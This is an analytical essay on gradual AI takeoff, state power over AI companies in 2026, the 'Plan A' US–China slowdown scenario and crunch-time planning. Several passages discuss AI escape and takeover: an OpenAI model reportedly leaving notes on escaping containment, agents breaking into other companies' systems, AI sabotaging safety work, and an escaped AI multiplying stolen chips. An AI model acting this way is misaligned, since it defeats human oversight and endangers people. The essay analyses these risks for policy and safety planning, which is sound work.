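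A gradual takeoff would give governments years to respond, which matters because they usually react slowly. If a project leaps to superintelligence in a few days, a president may hear about it only afterward. In a gradual takeoff, officials first encounter AI systems that are alarming but still easy to switch off. They then have time to hire experts, pass laws and try out their powers on companies that can't yet resist.

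### Why a state would step in

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argued that states would also have a strong motive to intervene. Many of Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts require an AI lab to gain overwhelming hard power and use it for one limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But a lab strong enough to do that everywhere could dictate anything else it liked. Christiano thought governments would rightly see this as a threat to their existence and would respond much more strongly and effectively than Yudkowsky expected.

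Good intentions would not help the laboratory much, because it could not prove that it would stop after disabling the chips. It would also have to prepare in secret, which would make its intentions look worse if anyone found out.

Christiano thought choosing this route over ordinary political persuasion required extreme confidence about how politics would go. He accepted that a worldwide restriction on computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

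He did not expect governments to handle AI well in general. In the same essay, he saw a good chance that the world's response to the danger would be totally unproductive, and wrote that Covid-19 had made him more pessimistic. The two views are compatible if governments are better at defending their own power than at managing an unfamiliar risk. A state might crush a company that attempted a pivotal act, then fail to prevent the disaster the company was worried about.

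### What Washington stopped in June 2026

The US government had its first serious chance to use its powers over advanced AI in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for such models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

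Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a binding order anyway. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a directive, received at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most powerful models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers late that evening.

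Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. It still complied, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Access began to return on 1 July, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

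On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It did this at the government's request, without waiting for an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said that the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center often criticises Trump, but the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation also concluded in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary scheme was really involuntary.

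These events show that the American government can take an American company's best product off the market within hours, without using force or asking a court first. They also show that making an example of one company can be enough to make another cooperate.

The legal basis for the controls was weak. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export law applies awkwardly to AI model access. A Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items might have provided a clearer basis, but the Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025. The weakness made little difference in June because the controls ended after 18 days, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer.

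The government stopped the release of the models, but not the research behind them. Anthropic kept the weights and chips, and its account of the directive doesn't suggest that its American employees had to stop using the models to build better ones. If governments often delay releases this way, customers and rivals will have less time to adapt to each generation of AI, while the developer will lose much less time. That weakens Christiano's premise that people deploy weaker AI before stronger AI arrives.

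The same powers do not work on open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on them must take effect before the developer publishes the weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, adds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. Washington could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening but has no way to withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could therefore help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

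### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also pressure a company by refusing to buy from it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. By that reasoning,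 almost any company that can update its AI could be a risk to the customers that rely on it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition that Anthropic filed on 13 October, asking all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to reply that Congress requires. On 20 November, before the court had decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) examined its record in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

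The Pentagon punished Anthropic but did not get the unrestricted Claude it wanted. It could do without Claude because it had other suppliers. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic. If one company had been years ahead of the rest, replacing it would have meant giving soldiers a much worse AI than they were used to. States therefore have more power over AI companies when several have similarly capable AI, as in 2026, than when one is far ahead.

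The dispute also shows that a state is not always a single actor. Judges can overturn a defence secretary's decisions, but here they took months to rule on one that the Pentagon wanted to apply immediately. If AI progress sped up sharply, a ruling that slow might come too late, after several new generations of AI.

### Signs from China

The Chinese government has even firmer control over its companies. In November 2020 it halted the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. There is little reason to think that a Chinese AI laboratory could refuse a similar order.

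It is less clear what China's leaders want to do with this control. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo guessed that they did not take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously. He also guessed that they thought time was on their side, in which case they would have little reason to agree to a slowdown.

Some evidence since then points the other way. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (*China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, ifeng, November 2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does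 global AI governance face?*, Qiushi, November 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk he had seen in an outlet this authoritative (*Trump on superintelligence*, LessWrong, November 2026). The essay does not set policy, and a government that fears a technology can still race to build it, but the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders are unaware of the risk.

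Neither the American nor the Chinese government can give orders to the other country's companies. Washington can limit which chips Chinese laboratories buy, and Beijing can limit which American products China imports. But either government would have to negotiate an agreement or launch an attack to stop a project in the other country.

### What states do not know

The strongest reason to doubt that states would have decisive power is that they know much less about AI than the companies do. According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), the directive of 12 June reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report. So the government seems to have learned about the danger from a private company that both supplies and competes with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system arbitrary, and suggests that officials may have been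 motivated more by their feud with the model's maker than by fear of the model. If so, although the directive is good evidence that the government can stop a company, it gives little reason to expect that the government will stop the right one at the right time.

The June order would not necessarily have warned officials about the systems that matter most in a sudden takeoff. It covers models that are good at hacking, so an AI that was brilliant at AI research but ordinary at hacking might fall outside it. It also ties the government's access to a planned release, but during a software intelligence explosion, the company might never plan to release its most important models.

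The administration also has not published the details of the scheme, which it reportedly finished in early August. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, or whether companies that join may still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable before its launch. If Washington ended such arrangements, even close allies would know less about the leading models.

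Inspections alone would not solve the problem. Kokotajlo imagines government auditors who visit a laboratory once a month, and a company that feels free to do as it likes between visits. The company might also tell the auditors that a dangerous training run was harmless safety research. Only an expert would know that this was false, and most of the experts work for AI companies.

A government could try to solve this by taking over the companies. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought this was the obvious political move and pointed to the Defense Production Act, which lets a US president direct private industry for national defence. Seizing a laboratory would give the government its model weights and computers in a day, but the government would still need the researchers to stay and cooperate.

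The line between states and companies may also blur. Kokotajlo thinks a president and the head of an AI company might fight over who commands the AI systems, and that the winner could become a dictator. In that case, a few people who controlled both a government and an AI company would hold decisive power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could act decisively by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, named this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres if nothing else works. Because each state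 expects this response, none makes the attempt.

This kind of deterrence denies every actor a clear moment for decisive action, including a government that would have used it well. It requires each state to see how close its rivals are to decisive power and to attack in time. A gradual takeoff makes both easier. In a slow-then-sudden takeoff, rivals may have to decide within weeks, using uncertain intelligence, whether an ordinary-looking data centre is about to give its owner control over them. They may start a needless war if they attack too early, or lose the chance to deter the owner if they wait too long. The threat of attack also doesn't protect against an AI that escapes from a project nobody considered aggressive.

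### The agreement in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The other way is for the leading states to stop racing. In a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments take "decisive action" that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, a new American president has five broad options around the end of the decade:

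| Plan | What the United States does |
| --- | --- |
| D | Lets its companies race |
| C | Slows them down, but by no more than its lead over China allows |
| B | Slows them down and also fights to hold back Chinese AI, for example by sabotage |
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly |
| S | Agrees with China to shut advanced AI development down |

Kokotajlo, who led the project, explained the four principles behind Plan A to 80,000 Hours. The first is to buy time by banning intelligence explosions. The second is to make research totally transparent. Laboratories would publish how they train their models and what is running in their research data centres, while customers' conversations would stay private. The third is to spread AI widely, so that companies in many countries can reach the same level. The fourth is to keep progress reversible, so that nobody has a much faster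 way to race if the deal breaks down.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the two governments would gain the time. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is possible because very few companies can design or make them. They then trace existing chips from sales records and the size of the data centres, and expect to find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Until it is ready, as Kokotajlo points out, inspectors could go to the data centres and check that the machines were off.

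The governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the best human experts. Companies can then run enormous numbers of AIs at that level, many of which work on making stronger AI safe, and the pause can last as long as that work takes. The result is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion, since the scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, far more than a four-year doubling requires.

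The plan accounts for cheating. If China hid the missing 1.5% of its chips and used them all for a secret project, the AI Futures Project calculates that the project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the huge open ones to need only months, which would make the present race even more frightening. Verification therefore works best in the kind of takeoff Christiano expected, with gradual progress that takes a lot of computing power.

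The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because its laboratories would publish their methods, but it would keep its lead in chips. Kokotajlo doubts that this concession is very large, since he assumes that Chinese intelligence already gets most of those methods. China would give up its chance of winning the race, which looks less valuable if it is losing.

### Objections to Plan A

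Davidson, who studied whether one country could outgrow the rest, criticised the plan for letting chips pile up. Kokotajlo acknowledges that this is dangerous, because with so many more chips, a race to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take only a month in 2033. He proposes making sure that each side can destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could be designed to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. Or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could seize the sites without attacking the builder's homeland.

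Davidson doubts that this threat would be believable. A country that retaliates against a nuclear attack has already suffered terrible losses, but one that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in return, along with a large part of its economy. The rival might therefore bet that it would hold back. Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat should hurt the country that makes it, because otherwise governments would use it in every trade dispute. He thinks they would carry it out if they believed they were about to lose everything, and that if they held back, it would probably be because the danger seemed moderate.

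That reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo thinks a misjudgment is the most likely way for the plan to fail. Regulators might approve an AI they wrongly believe is safe. He argues that publishing the research would at least let rival companies and outside scientists point out the mistake.

Davidson would do the opposite of Plan A and stop construction of new data centres while letting software improve. A broken deal would then be less dangerous, because data centres take a long time to build. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. More chips would also make it easier to use safe methods even if they were ten times less efficient. Davidson's version seems better if the deal is likely to collapse, and Kokotajlo's if it is likely to last.

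The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the plan focuses too much on rivalry with China, when domestic politics may matter more. Kokotajlo has largely accepted this and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, for example by requiring them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that about half of their computing power now goes to research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. It would slow China too, because Chinese laboratories copy so much from American ones.

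Many people doubt that either government would sign. The plan estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like it will happen, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He is somewhat encouraged that in June 2026 an administration that had opposed AI regulation suddenly blocked a model. But blocking one company's product for 18 days is much easier than restraining a whole industry for ten years. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. An agreement signed in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

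The AI Futures Project has tested some of this in about 100 war games, with players acting as governments, companies and AIs. In games with no agreement at the start, governments quite often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped. About ten games began with an informal agreement along the lines of Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, however, the players restricted computing power without requiring transparency and learned little about safety. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The plan's authors chose the players, who are not real governments, so the games are more useful for finding ways to fail than for estimating how likely each one is.

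### Is such an agreement an act or a process?

By Critch's definitions, Plan A is mostly a pivotal process, because it takes two governments, many companies and more than a decade of decisions. Kokotajlo compares it to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side staying in constant contact and changing the plan as they learn more, rather than signing a treaty and stopping there. He also wants each country to keep control of its own companies instead of having a single global regulator.

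The first step looks more like a pivotal act. Within a short time, two governments would take control of nearly all the world's AI chips and end all rapid attempts to build superintelligence. Together they would overpower everyone else, without either having to overpower the other. Chipmakers could sell only to licensed customers, and Alexander describes the other countries as observers who do not really get a vote. A company or a small state might find it hard to tell this from a decisive act by one very strong actor.

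The two governments would still need a version of the clean moment. They already have most of the power, because the chips and factories are on their territory or that of close partners. A gradual takeoff does not take this power from them, as it does from a company racing against equals. They can also revise their plan together, so it does not need to stay accurate for ten years. The hard part is that both governments have to recognize the danger at about the same time, while their laboratories are still close enough for a tie to seem fair. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and his scenario's agreement begins in 2029. He now thinks the United States should start earlier, because a breakthrough during the negotiations could give one side a reason to abandon them.

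## Is crunch time a useful concept for planning?

"Crunch time" is a short period in which people make an unusually large share of the important decisions about AI that can still be influenced. Thousands of people could be making these decisions, so crunch time does not require any single actor to be strong enough to settle the outcome. A gradual takeoff could therefore prevent any single actor from getting a decisive moment and still leave a crunch time to plan for.

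### A peak in the distribution of decisions

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes all the decisions that affect how advanced AI turns out as points on a timeline. A decision gets more weight if it has a larger effect or is easier to influence. Past decisions get no weight because nobody can change them. Crunch time is a short period that contains much of the remaining weight.

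The weights differ from person to person. Suppose a president's decision about an AI treaty has an importance of 1,000, on an invented scale, and a laboratory's choice of safety test has an importance of 1. A researcher at the laboratory might have a one in 100,000 chance of changing the president's decision, for a weight of 0.01, and a one in ten chance of changing the test, for a weight of 0.1. The test therefore deserves ten times as much of her attention, even though the treaty decision is 1,000 times as important.

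One reader of the post suggested examples of such decisions, including OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the choice of what to reward a model for in training, and the wording of a law. The reader also counted the decision to write an emergency plan, which people have to make before the emergency.

Hadshar sees three uses for the concept. It can help people decide when to stop building up money, skills and contacts and start using them. It can sum up a lot of information, such as fifteen things that have happened and fifty that may happen soon. And it can help many people coordinate, because they can agree in advance on what each will do when crunch time starts.

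The concept can also mislead, because the important decisions may not form a single peak. If there are several peaks, people who use up their resources in the first will have little left for the next. The most important decisions may already have been made. Or people's influence may decline slowly, as in gradual disempowerment, in which case waiting for a peak would be a mistake. Officials and AI researchers may also have their peaks at different times. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, was arguably a small peak for officials in Washington.

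Even a single peak could last a day or five years and involve one decision-maker or many thousands. People have used "crunch time" for anything from the last few months before superintelligence to the whole century, so two people who agree it is coming may be preparing for very different things.

The most serious problem is that nobody may know when crunch time has started. Hadshar describes one case where someone's probability that it is happening jumps from 5% to 65%, and another where it stays at 48% indefinitely. The second is plausible because labs may keep the key information to themselves and people haven't agreed on which signs to look for.

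### Cotra's plan for the window

Cotra explained her plan for crunch time in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 20 October 2025, before she joined METR. In her account, crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at the leading AI company. Progress that would otherwise take ten to thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. She imagines people learning that they have 6, 12 or 18 months until superintelligence.

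For part of that time, AI might be capable enough to do a great deal of research but not yet dangerous enough to take over. Cotra wants companies and governments to use this period to shift as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. The obvious first task is alignment, which means making sure that AI systems, and the later systems they help build, are honest and do what people want. AI could also find and fix flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them. It could help detect new pathogens sooner, and develop and manufacture medicines and protective equipment faster. And it could help people make better collective decisions, for example by searching for compromises that most of them would accept.

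Cotra points out that people have often used a technology to deal with problems it created. For example, cars helped criminals, but police use cars too. However, police had decades to adapt to cars, and people might have only a year to adapt to this kind of AI.

She doesn't think a year is enough. If there were a clear warning, she would vote to stretch the transition to ten years or longer. But she would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and then restart, because restarting could cause a sudden jump. Under her plan, a society could choose how much to slow down by setting the share of AI labour that goes into making more and better AI, anywhere from nearly all of it (the default) to none (a complete pause).

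The plan depends on several conditions:

- The window has to last at least about six months, even if nobody slows down.
- People have to notice that it is approaching.
- The AI systems of that time have to be useful for something other than AI research.

The first two would fail if AI went from a certain level of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks. The third could fail even in a long window. Cotra imagines AI systems that are brilliant at AI research and good at nothing else. Their skill might be as narrow as making later models learn from fewer examples. Wiblin objected that such narrow systems would not be very dangerous. Cotra replied that they might, almost by blind search, find a design that quickly becomes a general superintelligence. People would then have months of warning but no AI that could help them prepare. A similar problem arises if AI learns to design viruses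 before it can design defences against them.

The third condition looks partly satisfied in 2026, because AI abilities are uneven. Models could probably help with cyber defence and with alignment work that resembles ordinary machine learning, but less with politics and philosophy, where results are harder to check. Cotra notes that it is much easier to train an AI to write a convincing proposal for a new defence than to train one to run a year-long project with thousands of people and robots. She hopes AI systems that are good at AI research could fill some of these gaps by training specialised models, for example for biodefence.

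More AI labour would not speed everything up. American and Chinese officials would still have to meet and agree. Even in purely theoretical work, a hundred AI systems searching in parallel cannot start on the second step of a solution until one of them has found the first.

### Can people rely on AI they don't trust?

The obvious objection is that a misaligned AI cannot be relied on to solve alignment. Wiblin suggested that the plan might work better for other problems, such as biodefence. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do biodefence badly. It would also have a reason to sabotage work that helps people think more clearly, since they might then realise that it was misaligned.

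She answers that people can get useful work from AI without fully trusting it. They would combine alignment techniques with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and with control techniques, which aim to keep an AI from doing damage even if alignment fails. She is "reasonably bullish" about control for early systems that are not yet superintelligent. She admits that people may work too slowly to finish in time if they check everything, but that if they stop checking, they give the AI the power to take over.

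An incident in 2026 shows why this is hard. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes an OpenAI model that reportedly left notes for future models on how to escape the company's containment. The contents of the notes are still unclear. But if they did explain how to escape, the model left its successors the kind of help that Cotra's chain of AI systems, each helping to control the next, would have to prevent.

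Cotra's reply works best for tasks whose results people can check, such as a patch for a known software flaw. It is weaker for alignment research, because a subtly wrong result may look right until someone relies on it. The plan could therefore produce good cyber defences but fail at alignment, its most important task.

### Would companies redirect the labour?

If the plan fails, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that companies don't carry it out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say, more or less explicitly, that they will use AI to make later AI safe. But when she gave the interview, none had committed to redirecting any particular share of its AI labour to that work. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because it would be under enormous pressure to stay ahead.

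Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026. AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The safety share is far higher than Cotra's 100 in 100,000, but it covers only one week and doesn't commit Anthropic to a similar share during crunch time.

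In September 2026, six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. But in November, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) still called for a commitment with a specific number and trigger. It proposes that companies give 25% of their computing power to safety by the time AI reaches 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. By an older rule of thumb, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every five points, so AI at 205 could complete tasks about 150 times as long as GPT-6 Astra can. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI surpasses top experts at 210, so the commitment would take full effect very late. ptd accepts that the commitment isn't enough, but thinks companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent.

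*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes acting much sooner. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and companies would limit the share they use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

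The extra computing power for safety could also come from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In the main version, taking computing power from customers and using much of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Also cutting capability research improves these results by at most one percentage point. The exact numbers depend on how well safety research works, which nobody knows. The advice to start early fits Cotra's hope that companies will gradually raise safety's share of computing power, since large companies are bad at changing direction suddenly.

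*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies as of July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman has also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

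A law requiring companies to devote half their computing power to safety would not be simple either, because somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research. Cotra doubts that regulators have enough technical experts to do this. She also expects antitrust law to be an obstacle if the companies instead agree among themselves to devote half.

### One peak or ten even years

Planning for crunch time makes sense only if it leads to different actions from planning for ordinary years. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend over ten years. In one case, each year has a tenth of the total weight of decisions; in the other, a single year has 70% and the other nine share the rest equally. If each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good, multiplied by that year's weight, the foundation does best by dividing the money in proportion to the weights.

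In the even case, the foundation should spend $100 million a year. In the case with a peak, it should spend $700 million in the peak year and about $33 million in each of the others. It doesn't need to know in advance when the peak will come, because it can spend $33 million a year until the peak starts, and the total will be the same whichever year that is.

But crunch time changes the foundation's budget only if the foundation gets a usable signal of which year is the peak. If it has no such signal and each year is equally likely to be the peak, every year has an expected weight of a tenth and it should spend $100 million a year, as in the even case. With a perfect signal, its $1 billion does as much good as $2.8 billion would without one.

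If a false alarm leads the foundation to spend $700 million in the third year, it can afford only about $180 million for the real peak. Wiblin imagined donors hesitating for this reason, afraid of spending $10 billion on an intelligence explosion that never came.

A foundation that expects crunch time also has to prepare to spend quickly. At Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, a grant might pass through two to four layers of approval, and nobody would let a junior employee commit a billion dollars. She expects much of the money to go to AI labour instead of human researchers, so a foundation should track which of its projects AI can already do. Computing power may become very expensive just when the foundation needs it, so the foundation could own shares in companies such as Nvidia, or buy chips and rent them out until crunch time.

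The leading company might also refuse to sell access to its best models. Cotra guesses that the leaders will be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins, so competition will make them keep selling. She is much less sure about what happens later. If the decisions are spread evenly over ten years, the foundation would gain little from these precautions and should spend steadily on people and institutions that get better with experience.

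A government office faces a similar choice. If it expects a peak, it should decide beforehand what would trigger a response, who has the authority to act and what orders they would give, and then rehearse. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, to write guidelines for the "day after" an explosive rise in capabilities, including ways to move researchers and chips to other work without bankrupting the companies. They think the planning itself would be more valuable than following the guidelines exactly.

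If the decisions are spread evenly over time, an office that waits for a trigger will after five years have missed half of those it could have influenced. It should instead make smaller rules every year, see how they work and correct them. It also has less reason to ask for emergency powers, which a later government could misuse.

Since neither the office nor the foundation knows which case it is in, it makes sense to start with measures that help in both. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build. Cotra thinks it also takes years for the public to become familiar with an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China. Technology for checking that a rival is keeping an AI agreement has to exist before anyone signs one, and Fist and colleagues report that barely 50 people worldwide work on it. They recommend a CAISI budget of at least $84 million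 a year, partly because the government would benefit from understanding AI even if nobody fully automates AI research. Cotra adds that governments should start using AI early, or regulators will have "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have fast cars.

### What would mark the start?

In 2023, Hadshar had not seen any work on which concrete signs would show that crunch time was beginning. There are now many proposals, but the earlier signs tend to be less reliable.

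| Sign | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Best benchmark score of any internal model, reported every three months | Scores stop being informative once models pass nearly every test |
| Share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews | May rise without faster progress |
| List of actions that AI may take without human approval | Shows what AI is allowed to do, not how well it does it |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Also rises if chips become more expensive |
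| Rate at which the company makes discoveries | Very clear, but late and commercially sensitive |

Cotra proposed the two signs about benchmarks and code, and considers the rate of discovery the ultimate measure. The other signs come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which describes 14 measures. Chan and colleagues recommend using them together. For example, a rise in both the number of high-stakes decisions AI makes and the errors in its work would worry them more than a rise in either alone.

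Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss could therefore miss an acceleration from that stage of training. A series of limits has the advantage that nobody has to identify a single start to crunch time.

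Fist and colleagues also favour thresholds agreed in advance. If a company's automated research crossed one, the government would encourage the company to move resources into safety, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. One of their examples is an AI finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. That would be hard to miss, but it might come too late for a plan that needs six months.

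Current laws would not reveal most of these signs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models that companies use internally, but Fist and colleagues find that neither requires disclosures specific to automated AI research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, comes closer because it would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up AI research.

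People also disagree about who should see the information. Cotra prefers publication to the confidential reports that Chan and colleagues suggest, because a small government team might not understand the evidence quickly enough or persuade others to act on it. She compares a successful alarm to the weeks of public argument that ended Joe Biden's candidacy after his poor debate performance in 2024. She thinks it would help if a well-known sceptic such as Narayanan looked at the data and changed his mind. Companies have reasons to resist publication, because evidence of fast progress attracts imitators and slow progress discourages investors.

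Some companies have begun to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives figures for the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

The first results suggest that better access won't always produce a clear signal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model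 capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Planners may therefore face something like Hadshar's 48% for years. By the same rule as before, a foundation that puts the chance of a peak this year at 48% should spend about $350 million of its $1 billion now. If the peak doesn't come this year or in the next two, and each year looks just as uncertain, the foundation will have spent about three quarters of its money by the end of the third year.

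## Does gradual takeoff make the pivotal act the wrong thing to plan for?

Critics of the pivotal act often appeal to gradual takeoff, but they have different reasons for calling the act the wrong plan. Some think nobody will be able to carry it out, some think nobody will need to, and some think that just trying does harm. Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that nobody will need to. He calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" because aligned AI could greatly reduce the danger without any particular act being decisive.

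### Free energy

Christiano lists three ways aligned AI could help. It could advance alignment research, so that later projects are less likely to build something hostile. It could convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI, which should make restrictions easier to agree on. And it could use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

In physics, free energy is energy available to do work. Here it means opportunities that nobody has exploited yet but a very capable newcomer could. Imagine a hostile AI that escapes with 1,000 stolen chips and wants to earn money to buy more. If it is the only AI that can program well, it competes with people who charge $100 an hour. A chip that does the work of ten programmers then earns $1,000 an hour, enough to buy another $40,000 chip in 40 hours. By doubling its chips every 40 hours, the AI could have a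 million in about 17 days.

Now imagine that the same AI escapes into a world where thousands of companies already sell AI programming. Competition has pushed the price down almost to the cost of running the chips, so each chip makes a profit of 50 cents an hour and takes nine years to pay for another. The hostile AI is as capable as before, but other AI systems have already taken the easy profits. They could also have fixed the software flaws it would have used to steal more chips.

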